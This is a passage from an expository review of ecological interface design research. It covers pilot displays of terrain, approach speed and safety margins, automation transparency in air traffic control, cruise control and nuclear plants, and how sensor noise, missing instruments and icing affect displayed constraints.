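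That last result doesn't fit the theory. The advisory display should have been least useful when the arrow was late and the trees were hard to see. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots compensated with extra mental effort. With so few unsafe passes, the differences could also be due to chance.

The pilots' confidence, rated from one to seven, gives a clearer pattern:

| Average confidence | Normal situations | Unexpected situations |
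|---|---|---|
| Advisory display | 6.17 | 4.42 |
| Constraint display | 5.00 | 4.92 |

Pilots preferred the advisory display when everything worked, but slightly preferred the constraint display when something failed. Their preference changed mostly because they lost confidence in the advice. Only pilots with fewer than 1,000 flight hours rated the constraint display lower in normal situations.

Borst, Mulder and van Paassen had found a similar reversal among pilots of fixed-wing aircraft. *Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness*, a thesis on pilots who keep their own distance from other traffic, reports that they could fly as safely and effectively with an ecological display as with explicit advice. But it warns that the ecological display may become too complex to use alone as designers add constraints, and it recommends using both kinds of display together.

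The helicopter task may have been a poor test of the constraint display. Pilots had experienced one detection failure in training and knew that more would follow. Climbing was always the right response, and the baseline display and the view outside already gave them most of what they needed. Friesen and colleagues therefore recommend longer scenarios in which pilots can't predict the event or the right response.

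### Flaps, landing gear and stalling

An aircraft's limits also change during flight. Before landing, pilots extend the flaps, which lets the aircraft fly more slowly without stalling, and lower the landing gear, which adds drag and reduces the aircraft's ability to climb. In *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, Van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025) drew these changes on a display that shows the flight from the side.

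An arrow represents the aircraft's velocity, and an outline around its tip encloses the speeds and climb rates that the aircraft can sustain. The outline moves when the flaps or gear move. Dashed outlines show where it would move if the pilot changed the flaps or gear.

The display also shades the speeds below the minimum for the final approach in orange. This minimum is an intentional constraint, set above the physical stall speed:

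minimum approach speed = 1.3 × stall speed + a correction of 0 to 20 knots

If the stall speed is 90 knots, the minimum is at least 117 knots. The 27 knots in between give the pilot time to respond to a gust or a mistake.

Sixteen licensed pilots flew approaches in a simulated small jet, breaking off each landing at 600 feet and climbing away. They flew by hand in mild turbulence and used both the new display and a version without the outline. With the new display, they kept significantly more speed in reserve and spent less time below the minimum. Eleven never went below it in their four normal flights.

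They also followed the target speeds significantly less accurately. Much of this is the same behaviour measured another way. When the pilots broke off the landing, the target speed equalled the minimum, so a pilot who tracked it closely in turbulence would keep dipping below the minimum. Pilots who could see the minimum stayed a little above it. Van Geel and colleagues don't claim this was safer. A brief dip below the minimum may be harmless, and a larger speed reserve may not be worth the loss of accuracy.

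Each pilot also faced one equipment failure with each display, either landing gear that would not retract or flaps that stuck partway. Pilots diagnosed 12 of 16 failures with the new display and 8 of 16 with the old one. Five pilots diagnosed the failure only with the new display, and one did so only with the old. If the display made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

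However, the way pilots found the gear failures supports the design. They often noticed that the gear was still down when they retracted the flaps and the outline took on an unfamiliar, downward-pointing shape. One pilot explained that after a few flights they knew how the outline should move, so they looked for a cause when it moved differently. Three pilots with recent simulator experience diagnosed every failure within ten seconds on either display. Practice may therefore matter more than the display, although three pilots are too few to settle this.

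### Do pilots use up the margin?

A common objection to ecological displays is that people may use up the safety margin once they can see the limit, a risk Rasmussen accepted.

Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2010) provided the first evidence in *Design and Simulator Evaluation of an Ecological Synthetic Vision Display*, where they tested the terrain display in an emergency climb. According to Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, pilots no longer hit the terrain once they could see the aircraft's climb performance, but they also cleared the terrain by significantly less.

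Fewer collisions are an obvious gain. A pilot who clears a ridge by 50 feet instead of 2,000 also does no damage, but has little room for anything the calculation omits, such as an engine failure during the climb.

Pilots may not have chosen to fly so low. The display showed whether the aircraft would clear the ridge, but not by how many feet. A gap of one degree above a ridge equals a little over 400 feet at 4 nautical miles, but only about 100 feet at 1 nautical mile. When Comans later tested a similar display, two pilots deliberately flew less than 500 feet above the terrain. In about ten other cases, the pilots were mostly unaware that they had gone so low. That was about a third of the number in the 2010 experiment, in which the pilots had less freedom to turn.

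The other evidence comes from a side-view display that combined mountains and traffic. Rijneveld, Borst and colleagues, in *Towards Integrating Traffic and Terrain Constraints into a Vertical Situation Display*, divided twelve professional pilots into two groups. One group had a basic display of terrain and traffic, and the other also saw which speeds and climb angles would lead to a conflict. Comans reports the results:

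| | Basic display | With conflict zones |
|---|---|---|
| Entered another aircraft's protected zone | 5 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Entered the safety layer above the terrain | 0 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Hit the terrain | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The four intrusions are weak evidence. Even if all the encounters were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. They weren't independent, because each pilot flew several scenarios, so one or two bold pilots could account for all four intrusions. Rijneveld and colleagues thought the pilots had simply been trying to stay close to their assigned route.

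The helicopter experiment found no clear sign that pilots were drawn towards the limit. Friesen and colleagues had predicted that pilots would reduce their clearance in normal flight once they knew how late they could climb, but clearance didn't change significantly. All three displays drew the required 10 feet around each obstacle, partly to discourage pilots from aiming at the treetops. Seeing that margin may have kept pilots from reducing their clearance beyond it.

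### Drawing the required margin

Comans, Borst and colleagues (2013) tested this idea on the terrain display. In *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems*, they argue that ecological displays draw people towards the limit when designers model only the physics of the work and leave out its rules. A display with only the terrain and the climb limit doesn't show the pilot the height that regulations require.

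The researchers therefore copied the outline of the terrain, raised it by 1,000 feet, and drew it in amber behind the real terrain. The pilot has to point the aircraft above the amber layer to keep the required clearance. The layer also gives a rough idea of distance because it looks thicker as it gets closer, growing from about 2 degrees of the picture at 4 nautical miles to about 9 degrees at 1 nautical mile.

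Sixteen pilots took part, nine of them commercial pilots and seven recent graduates. In the scenario, they had flown a small propeller aircraft into the wrong fjord and were low on fuel, with ridges of about 3,000 feet between them and the airport. Their map gave 4,000 feet as the minimum safe altitude, but nobody told them to stay above it or to avoid the amber layer. Each pilot made eight flights with the layer and eight without it, and the display showed the physical limits on all of them.

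The pilots kept significantly more clearance when they could see the layer (F = 5.44, p < 0.05). In the easier scenarios, they came within 900 feet of the terrain in only one of 32 flights at each level of aircraft performance. The improvement was smaller in the harder scenarios, where the aircraft needed full power from the start to stay above the layer.

Most pilots used the layer to adjust their flying. In the easier scenarios, they changed their method in 29% of flights, choosing just enough power and climb to keep the aircraft's path above the amber, which saved fuel while preserving the margin. In the harder scenarios, they changed their route in 40% of flights, often because they could see the lowest point of the layer and steer for it. Some aimed just below the top of the layer, accepting a small violation for a shorter route. Without the layer, they would have needed a map, a position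 and a calculation to do this safely.

Once a pilot flew below the required height, the layer filled the whole upper part of the picture with amber, so a minor violation looked the same as a dangerous one. Comans suggests using different shades for different clearances.

The calculated climb limit could also mislead pilots because it could fall during the climb. A pilot who had aimed exactly at it could then not keep climbing at that angle. In half the scenarios, the aircraft's best climb angle shrank from 4.5 degrees to 1 degree as it gained height. Some pilots saw that the limit was above the layer at first and didn't notice that the margin was too small for the rest of the climb.

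### Is the method responsible?

Comans, citing *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014), replies that the method does not necessarily draw pilots towards the limit. If designers include the rules in their analysis of the work domain, the display can show those rules too. Vicente and Rasmussen count such rules among the constraints, so a display that shows only physical constraints applies their method incompletely.

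Showing pilots only the rule and hiding the physical limit could also be dangerous. Comans cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell into a steep dive in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling harder than the aircraft's design limits allowed, which damaged the aircraft but left it able to fly. He argues that the aircraft would probably have crashed if an automatic system had enforced the design limit.

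The terrain experiment only partly supports the reply. When pilots adjusted their power to fly just above the amber layer, they were still flying along a visible edge, although it was now 1,000 feet from the rock. Drawing the margin seems to have moved the limit that pilots sought, but they still sought one. That may be enough for safety if the designer has put the margin in the right place.

Rijneveld's display is harder to reconcile with the reply because it already included a safety margin above the terrain, and pilots flew into that margin anyway. Comans blames the display's symbols. Traffic conflicts appeared as solid triangles, while a thin line marked the climb angle needed to clear the terrain, so the terrain may have looked less important.

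Comans redesigned the display to draw both hazards in the same style, with one zone for the physical danger and another for the required margin around it. Eight experienced pilots and eight students flew four conflicts, half of them with the new version and half with Rijneveld's. The new version did not increase terrain clearance, but the flights varied less from person to person, which may mean that people had a clearer idea of where the limits were. Comans attributes the disappointing result mainly to short training and to scenarios that didn't require the extra information. Both explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the result, so a further experiment would have to test them.

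Van Geel's pilots kept well above the orange zone, which gives some independent support for drawing the margin. But their display added both the physical outline and the minimum approach speed, so the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

None of these experiments compared all three kinds of display: a conventional one, one with only the physical limit, and one with both the limit and the margin. Comans's terrain experiment showed that the amber layer increased clearance. Because it had no conventional display, it couldn't show whether pilots kept as much clearance as they would have without any ecological display. The order in which pilots saw the displays might also have mattered. One pilot said that starting with the layer had changed how he flew without it. Comans calls the effect of order nearly significant, with p = 0.064, but the F value he reports, 0.687, corresponds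 to a p of about 0.42.

The pilots in the fjords also had a reason to take shortcuts, because they were low on fuel, and in a simulator they lacked the fear that might have kept them higher. Each made only 16 short flights, whereas an airline pilot who saw the amber layer every day might learn to rely on it or ignore it.

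## Do such displays help people catch automation that is wrong?

Ecological displays have helped people catch some automation errors, but people who notice an error do not always reject the faulty advice. In an air traffic experiment, an improved solution space diagram helped people identify the aircraft that caused a series of bad recommendations, yet they still accepted many of those recommendations. In a driving simulator, people braked sooner when a display showed the limits of their cruise control.

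The pilots in the terrain and traffic experiments decided for themselves how to fly, whereas a supervisor has to judge a computer's decisions, often within seconds. The supervisor can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice.

### The constraints and the reasoning

Suppose a computer advises an air traffic controller to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left. The solution space diagram shows whether that heading is free of conflicts and which other headings are, but not why the computer chose it. A display of the computer's reasoning might show which other aircraft it was avoiding, which position report it had used, and where it predicted both aircraft would be in five minutes. Researchers use the term "automation transparency" for the degree to which a display reveals what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

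Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show why a supervisor may need to see the automation's reasoning. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes the software involved, MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both accidents the sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. The flight manual did not mention MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active. The pilots could see the nose dropping, but a clearer display of the aircraft's limits would not have shown them the cause.

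Seeing the automation's reasoning might not have been enough by itself either, because pushing the nose down was the logical response to the false reading. To recognise the reading as false, a pilot would have had to compare it with other evidence, such as the horizon and the airspeed. A supervisor therefore needs to know what information the automation is acting on and to have a view of the system to check it against.

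The display is most useful for catching automation errors if it uses different data from the automation. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the display will match the automation's advice and both will be wrong.

### Conflict advice from a wrong position

*Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) describes an experiment on this problem at Delft University of Technology. A later journal article from the same group appears to analyse the same experiment but reports some results differently.

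The screen showed aircraft on the map at their radar positions, but the conflict zones in the solution space diagram and the computer's advice both used positions that the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in such broadcasts, partly because messages arrive late. A late message places an aircraft behind its true position.

Because the two sources are separate, a controller can see the error. Each triangle in the diagram should point roughly towards the aircraft that causes it. Suppose radar shows an intruder 20 miles due north, flying west, but its broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind. The diagram then treats the intruder as if it were farther east, at a bearing of

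arctan(7.5 / 20) ≈ 20.6°

The triangle therefore points about 21 degrees too far to the right, and a controller who notices this knows that one of the two positions is wrong.

The same error hides a real conflict. With a separation limit of 5 miles, the forbidden relative velocities should run from 14.5 degrees left of north to 14.5 degrees right. The diagram marks them from about 7 to 34 degrees right of north, so about three quarters of the real danger zone looks safe.

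The error is harder to see when the intruder is farther away, but it is no less serious. At 50 miles, the triangle is only 8.5 degrees out of line. The danger zone is also narrower, though, so the diagram still leaves about three quarters of it unmarked. The Delft researchers judged that nobody would notice an error of this size by eye beyond about 50 miles.

In crowded traffic the triangles overlap, and a controller can lose track of which one belongs to which aircraft, so the researchers linked the map and the diagram. Pointing the mouse at an aircraft lit up its triangle, and clicking on a triangle lit up its aircraft on the map. These links connect different levels of the abstraction hierarchy, since the aircraft is a physical object and the triangle represents its effect on where other aircraft can safely fly. Bijsterbosch cites an experiment by Ham and Yoon on a nuclear cooling system,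 in which operators performed better with a display that made such links explicit.

Sixteen students and staff took part. None had worked as a controller, but all already knew how the diagram was built. Eight had the diagram with the links, and the other eight had the diagram alone.

Each measured scenario lasted just over three minutes and ran at three times normal speed, with about 11 aircraft at the same altitude. The computer gave four recommendations per scenario and carried each one out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In the scenarios with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a false position, which made three of the four recommendations wrong. A typical wrong recommendation sent an aircraft through a gap between two triangles when the lagging aircraft was blocking that gap. The researchers had scripted the advice so that everyone would receive the same recommendations,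 but told participants that a computer had generated it.

Participants knew that position errors might occur, and two had occurred in training, so the fault was not an unanticipated event in Vicente and Rasmussen's sense. The experiment tested whether people could find a known kind of error among many aircraft under time pressure.

### Finding the fault and rejecting the advice

The journal article compares the two groups on several measures:

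| Measure | With the links, compared with the diagram alone |
|---|---|
| Identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error | More often; significant only in unstructured traffic (p = 0.046) |
| Rejected wrong advice | More often, but not significantly |
| Time to respond to advice | Longer in structured traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Number of diagrams opened | Higher in structured traffic with a fault (p = 0.035) |
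| Workload | No significant difference |

In structured traffic, aircraft followed organised routes that crossed near the centre of the airspace. In unstructured traffic, the crossing points were scattered, so the triangles were harder to match to aircraft and the links could help more.

Bijsterbosch reports that the links significantly improved detection in both kinds of traffic. The two accounts may differ because Bijsterbosch counted anyone who identified the faulty aircraft, whereas the article counted only those who also explained that the aircraft's broadcast position was lagging. According to Bijsterbosch, people in both groups noticed that something was wrong, but those with the links were better at finding the aircraft responsible.

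Participants nevertheless accepted much of the wrong advice. Only three of the 16 rejected all or nearly all of it, and one person in each group rejected none. Two of those three had the links and mostly clicked on the triangles near the recommended heading, which quickly narrows the search to the relevant aircraft. A third person with the links used the same method but was less successful. The others with the links more often pointed at aircraft on the map one at a time.

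The article concludes that acceptance of the advice was a poor measure of whether participants had detected the fault. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after accepting or rejecting the computer's advice about it, and ten of the 16 used the buttons mainly to gain manual control. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have made it the more convenient choice. Someone could therefore have spotted the fault, accepted the advice and then chosen a different course by hand.

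Other participants misdiagnosed the error. They thought the false position lay to one side of the aircraft's track, which would make the triangle slightly too wide or too narrow. They therefore considered the advice inefficient but safe, so they accepted it, adjusted the course, and had to correct it again later.

The diagram may have encouraged people to take over, because participants who disliked the computer's choice could easily use the diagram to find another safe one. With the links, participants gave more instructions that changed only an aircraft's speed, apparently because they had seen more ways to solve a conflict. The researchers describe this as a dilemma, because a display that helps people judge advice also gives them more reasons to disagree with it, even when it is correct. Earlier research had found that controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way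 of resolving conflicts, so a rejection may reflect a preference rather than a detected fault.

With eight people in each group and several measures tested, p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence. Both groups had the solution space diagram, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the links, not whether the diagram is better than an ordinary radar screen. An ordinary screen would not have shown a false gap, but participants would have had to work out the conflicts in their heads.

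### Drawing the limits of cruise control

Automation can also be wrong when all its data are correct, because the situation is beyond what it can handle. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) designed an ecological display that showed this limit and tested it on 24 drivers in a simulator.

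The display combined three quantities in one moving shape:

- The time headway set the shape's height on the screen. It is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and the shape sank as it shrank.
- The time to collision set how tall the shape was. It is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and the shape grew taller as it fell.
- The difference in speed between the two cars set the shape's width.

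The shape was a triangle like a yield sign when the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked a headway of 1.5 seconds and the point where the cruise control reached its maximum braking of 0.28 g. A driver who saw the shape cross the braking lines could tell that the automation could not slow the car enough.

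For example, if two cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds (37.5 m), and the car in front brakes at 0.9 g for half a second, it loses about 4.4 m/s. The following car's cruise control, braking at 0.28 g, needs about 1.6 seconds to lose the same speed, and the gap shrinks in the meantime. In the drives with heavy traffic, Seppelt and Lee had the car ahead brake about this hard, for up to a second at a time, so that the cruise control repeatedly could not match its braking.

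In other drives, heavy rain stopped the radar from detecting the car ahead, and the cruise control sped up towards 55 mph as if the road were clear. The display's shape faded as the rain grew heavier and froze whenever the radar failed. Half the comparisons involved a limit on braking, and the other half involved a failed sensor. Drivers could switch the cruise control on and off as they liked, and each drive contained up to 44 failures, depending on how much they used it.

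In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often when the cruise control reached its limit. Their reaction time stayed about the same however serious the failure was, whereas drivers without the display reacted more slowly to more serious failures. The drivers with the display had no collisions and the others had five (p = 0.025). That p-value is valid only if the collisions were independent, and one or two careless drivers could have caused most of them.

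The researchers also sorted 163 takeovers by how close the cars were and how hard the driver braked:

| Takeovers | No display | Ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| With a comfortable margin | 27 | 38 |
| With little margin left | 49 | 49 |
| Early takeovers of the kind typical of heavy traffic, before the hardest braking | 2 | 9 |

The last row is a subset of the first. Drivers with the display took over early in traffic more often, but they made as many late takeovers as the other group. The overall proportion of safe takeovers did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups used the cruise control for about two thirds of the time when it was working normally, so the display did not make drivers avoid it.

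The display gave no significant benefit in rain. Most drivers had already switched the cruise control off, so they experienced few failures and made only 46 brake responses to them. Seppelt and Lee also suspected a design fault, because the fading colour made it harder to see that the shape had frozen. Drivers also had fewer cues to a radar failure than to hard braking by the car ahead. They can see hard braking both on the road and on the display, but a radar failure has no visible connection to what the other car is doing.

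The display did not appear to add to the drivers' workload. While driving, they listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average and those without it in 4.1, with no significant difference in accuracy. In traffic, the difference in response time was similar but narrowly missed significance.

Seppelt and Lee concluded that informing drivers may work better than warning them. Their experiment could not test this, because it compared the display with no display, not with a collision warning. The automation also failed far more often than it would on a real road. This would have kept both groups alert, so the display might help more when failures are rare, though drivers might also stop looking at it.

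### What happens when people see the reasoning?

Experiments on automation transparency have also produced mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks and other automation attached to individual parts of the plant. An interlock blocks an unsafe action, for example by preventing a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. Crews performed better with these displays.

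The benefit did not reappear in the last study, where the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activity. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers against assuming that transparency helps with automation that acts more like an independent agent. The type of automation may explain the difference, but so may the separate displays, which required the operator to relate one screen to another. By contrast, an interlock's status can appear beside the pump it blocks, where the operator is already looking.

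Much of the other research uses a model developed for military systems, which divides transparency into three levels. The first level shows the automation's goals and current actions, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcomes it expects. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model. People's performance and trust improved only sometimes as the display revealed more, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put the same kind of information at different levels in different experiments, which makes the results hard to combine. The reviewers recommended adding a control group that saw none of this information.

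In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Heavier traffic generally reduced the navigators' situation awareness and increased their workload, whatever the display showed. Transparency did keep their comprehension of the system's reasoning good in heavy traffic. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise care with such displays where people have to act quickly.

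### Following good advice is different from catching bad advice

A person can get better results from an automated aid without catching any more of its mistakes. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. Someone who accepts 60% of its advice at random, and makes the right choice whenever they reject wrong advice, will be right 56 times. Someone who accepts all of its advice will be right 80 times but catch none of its mistakes.

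In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions in a simplified ship simulation. In the first experiment, some participants learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. They performed better because they followed its advice more, so their improvement is not evidence that they had become better at spotting the aid's errors.

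Researchers have to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately to measure whether a display helps people catch automation errors. A 2024 experiment on automated advice did this, and varied whether people saw the automation's confidence level. When the stated confidence was low, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the correct advice. They also took longer and reported more workload. They had become more sceptical of the advice in general, and showing the confidence level brought no overall benefit, with or without a transparent display.

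People can also adjust their reliance without any such figure. In a 2019 experiment on road traffic management, participants used two ecological displays with automation whose reliability varied, and they adapted their decisions to its reliability although the displays did not show it. Participants completed the task faster with the display that placed related information closer together, because they gathered information more quickly. When the automation was unreliable, they made more cautious decisions but spent about as long gathering information. As in the Delft experiment, both groups had an ecological display, so the comparison cannot show whether a conventional one would have done worse.

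Better evidence that transparency helps people tell good advice from bad comes from research on controlling uninhabited vehicles. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automated advice more accurately when the display revealed more about it. Letting operators choose how much to see is a natural way to reduce clutter, but participants who had that choice did no better than those with a fixed setting.

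The burden transparency places on operators depends partly on how much else they have to do. Most tests of the military model found weak or non-significant effects on workload, but Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment in which the extra information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They therefore accept that some automation should stay out of sight. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects a skid in the background, and a driver would gain little from watching it work. Boeing treated MCAS the same way because it wrongly assumed that pilots would never need to intervene.

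## What happens when the display's own sensors or model are wrong?

In experiments with simulated plants, people kept the benefit of an ecological display when its sensors were noisy, but lost it when the display had to calculate important values from too few instruments. A displayed safety boundary can also become wrong when damage or ice moves the real one.

Vicente and Rasmussen admitted most of these weaknesses in 1992. Designers can only display the constraints they know about. Sensors are noisy and no model matches a plant exactly, so the measured values never quite fit the expected relations, even when nothing is broken. Existing sensors can't measure some functional variables. Vicente and Rasmussen called for experiments on how well people perform with an ecological display under such uncertainty.

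The reservoir equations leave out heat lost through the walls. If that loss is 20 kW, the energy balance is wrong by 20 kW all day, and operators learn to ignore the gap. A fault that shifts the balance by 20 kW the other way would then close the gap and make the plant look healthier than usual. The equations also assume that the water is fully mixed. If the warmest water collects at the top, near the thermometer, the display overstates the stored energy even though every sensor is working.

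### How much noise can a balance tolerate?

Suppose each flow meter on the reservoir has an independent standard error of 2%. At an inflow of 10 kg/s and an outflow of 7 kg/s, the errors are 0.2 and 0.14 kg/s. The error of the difference between them is

√(0.2² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.24 kg/s

A leak of 2 kg/s is about eight times the error and stands out. A leak of 0.2 kg/s is smaller than the error, so the operator can't distinguish it from noise in a single reading.

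Averaging 25 independent readings cuts random error to a fifth, or about 0.05 kg/s, which makes the small leak visible. But if a meter always reads 2% high, the average will be 2% high too.

The operator also has to compare the flows with the rise in the water level, which has its own error. If the gauge is accurate to 5 kg, the rate of rise calculated from two readings has an error of about 0.7 kg/s when they are taken ten seconds apart and about 0.12 kg/s when they are taken a minute apart. Even the 2 kg/s leak is less than three times the combined error of the flows and the level after ten seconds, but more than seven times that error after a minute. Smoothing the display over a longer period therefore makes it more reliable but delays the evidence of a fault.

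A larger plant has more balances to check, and so more false alarms. If the display flags any balance that is off by more than two standard errors, it will flag a healthy one about 5% of the time. With 50 independent, healthy balances, it will flag at least one about 90% of the time. Operators who see this every day may stop responding to the flags. Rasmussen had already found that operators tended to distrust an instrument that pointed to something rare.

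### Two opposite predictions

Bijsterbosch, whose air traffic experiment involved false aircraft positions, sets out two predictions about bad sensors. One is that an ecological display will expose them, because a false reading breaks a relationship the operator can see. The other is that operators will mistake the displayed state for the real one, because the display is so easy to read.

Some control theorists fear that people will overlook faulty sensors, so they would rather leave the whole diagnosis to a computer model. Supporters of ecological interface design reply that the model may be inadequate in an unanticipated event, when a person might still work out what has happened. Both approaches need a correct model, since the ecological display also gets the relations it shows from one.

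### Noisy sensors

St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested the effect of sensor noise in DURESS III, a later version of the simulated two-reservoir plant. Participants controlled the plant with either an ecological or a non-ecological display while the researchers gradually increased the noise in selected sensors on the plant's physical components.

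Participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. They also controlled the plant more steadily, with fewer and shorter swings around the targets. A related analysis of three studies, which varied whether early faults and sensor noise were present, also favoured the ecological display, although earlier reports had found no difference in performance.

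The advantage therefore persisted across the range of noise that St-Cyr and colleagues tested. Their explanation, which Bijsterbosch quotes, is that a display showing several levels of the abstraction hierarchy may still be correct at one level when another is wrong. For example, if a valve's position reading is erratic but the flow meter downstream works, the operator can ignore the reading and adjust the valve until the flow is right.

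This seems to conflict with Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's experiment, in which people's control became much less stable when the scales on the balances were wrong. The type of error may explain the difference. Random noise makes a line shake around its correct position, so a person can see the shaking and estimate the correct position. A wrong scale moves the line without making it shake, so it looks as trustworthy as before. A sensor with a constant error has the same effect, so a test with random noise can't show how people would cope with it.

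St-Cyr and colleagues also measured how well people controlled the system, not whether they diagnosed the fault. A person can bring the water to the right temperature without knowing which sensor is bad.

In an earlier comparison of power plant displays, Burns found that people noticed sensor failures fastest when the display did little to bring related values together, but diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately with the display that brought those values together the most. An odd reading may be easier to spot on its own, but the operator needs the related values to tell whether the sensor or the plant has failed.

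### Too few sensors

A plant may also lack the sensors that an ecological display needs. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, studied this with a simulated pasteurization plant. Some versions of the ecological display had a dedicated sensor for each functional value, while others calculated those values from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. For comparison, participants used a conventional plant diagram that showed the measured data as numbers.

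The ecological display helped people diagnose faults when it had dedicated sensors. When it relied on distant sensors, it still helped them notice faults and reason about them in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate.

Suppose a pipe supplies two reservoirs. The meter at the pump reads 16 kg/s and the branch to the second reservoir carries 6 kg/s, so the computer calculates that the first receives 10 kg/s, assuming no leaks. If the first branch leaks 2 kg/s, only 8 kg/s arrives and the computer's figure is 2 kg/s too high.

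| | Inflow calculated from the pump | Inflow measured at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed inflow | 10 kg/s | 8 kg/s |
| Displayed outflow | 7 kg/s | 7 kg/s |
| Rise the display predicts | 3 kg/s | 1 kg/s |
| Actual rise | 1 kg/s | 1 kg/s |
| Where the balance breaks | In the reservoir | In the pipe |

The operator can see that 2 kg/s is missing with either arrangement, but with the calculated inflow they look for the leak in the wrong place.

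A display can also hide a leak by assuming conservation of mass to fill in a missing measurement. Suppose the reservoir has no outflow meter, so the computer calculates outflow by subtracting the rise in stored mass from the inflow. With an inflow of 10 kg/s and a rise of 1 kg/s, it displays an outflow of 9 kg/s. If the true outflow is 7 kg/s and the reservoir is leaking 2 kg/s, the display counts the leak as outflow. The displayed balance will always look perfect because the computer calculates the outflow by assuming that it balances.

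Reising and Sanderson (2004) compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with ample or minimal instrumentation. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and ample instruments. With minimal instruments, they did worse on both displays, but their performance fell much more with the ecological one. They then did slightly worse with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

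This large fall shows that the ecological display's advantage can disappear when instrumentation is poor. It also helps explain why Reising found that the ecological display was no better on average for diagnosis or control, since averaging over good and poor instrumentation can hide a benefit that depends on good instrumentation. The comparison had only two levels of instrumentation, so it doesn't show whether performance would decline gradually or abruptly as a plant lost one sensor after another.

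Reising found that sensor failures did not seem to harm steady-state control with either display. This fits the results for noise and suggests that people can keep a plant running with imperfect data more easily than they can explain what is wrong with it.

Companies that want an ecological display may have to pay for extra sensors as well as new screens. Reising extended the abstraction hierarchy to help designers work out which instruments a display needs. Designers who skip this step may discover only after designing the display that the plant cannot supply its data.

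### Calculating what no sensor can measure

Vicente and Rasmussen suggested mathematically estimating variables that no sensor can measure. They cite a "compensated level", calculated for a system that first responds in the wrong direction. In a boiler, for example, adding cold water can collapse some of the steam bubbles, so the measured level drops at first even though the boiler now holds more water.

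The usual tool is an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and uses measurements to correct itself. For the mass in the reservoir, with M for the measured value and M̂ for the estimate, it could be

dM̂/dt = Wᵢ − Wₒ + L(M − M̂)

The first two terms predict the change from the inflow and outflow. The last term pulls the estimate towards the measurement, with a strength the designer sets through L. Increasing L makes the estimate depend less on the model but follow more of the gauge's noise.

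Suppose the reservoir leaks 2 kg/s and the model doesn't include the leak. The estimate rises too fast until the correction cancels the error, which happens when the estimate exceeds the measurement by 2/L. With L at 0.01 per second, that gap is 200 kg. A display that shows only the estimate will therefore overstate the contents by 200 kg. If it also shows the gap, the operator can see that something is wrong.

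### When ice or damage moves the boundary

An aircraft's safety boundary can move during a flight. If ice forms on the wings or part of a wing breaks off, the aircraft may stall at a higher speed. The stall speed is

stall speed = √(2W / (ρSC))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach before it stalls. Ice lowers C, and the stall speed rises.

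On the approach display that Van Geel's pilots used, for example, a stall speed of 90 knots gives a minimum approach speed of 117 knots. The table shows how the margin would change if ice reduced the wing's maximum lift and the display stayed the same.

| Loss of maximum lift | Real stall speed (knots) | Real margin at 117 knots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 27 |
| 20% | 101 | 16 |
| 30% | 108 | 9 |
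| 40% | 116 | 1 |

A pilot at 117 knots would still be at the edge of the orange zone and would see a comfortable margin above the displayed stall speed. With a 40% loss of lift, the actual stall speed would be only slightly below 117 knots.

To correct the display, a computer has to estimate the new boundary during the flight. Lombaerts and colleagues have worked on computing the safe envelope of a damaged or iced aircraft and showing it to the pilots. In general, such a calculation has three steps:

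1. Use the sensors to estimate how much lift and drag the aircraft now produces and how well its controls work.
2. Calculate the combinations of speed, climb and turn that it can hold steadily.
3. Calculate the states from which it can still return to one of those combinations.

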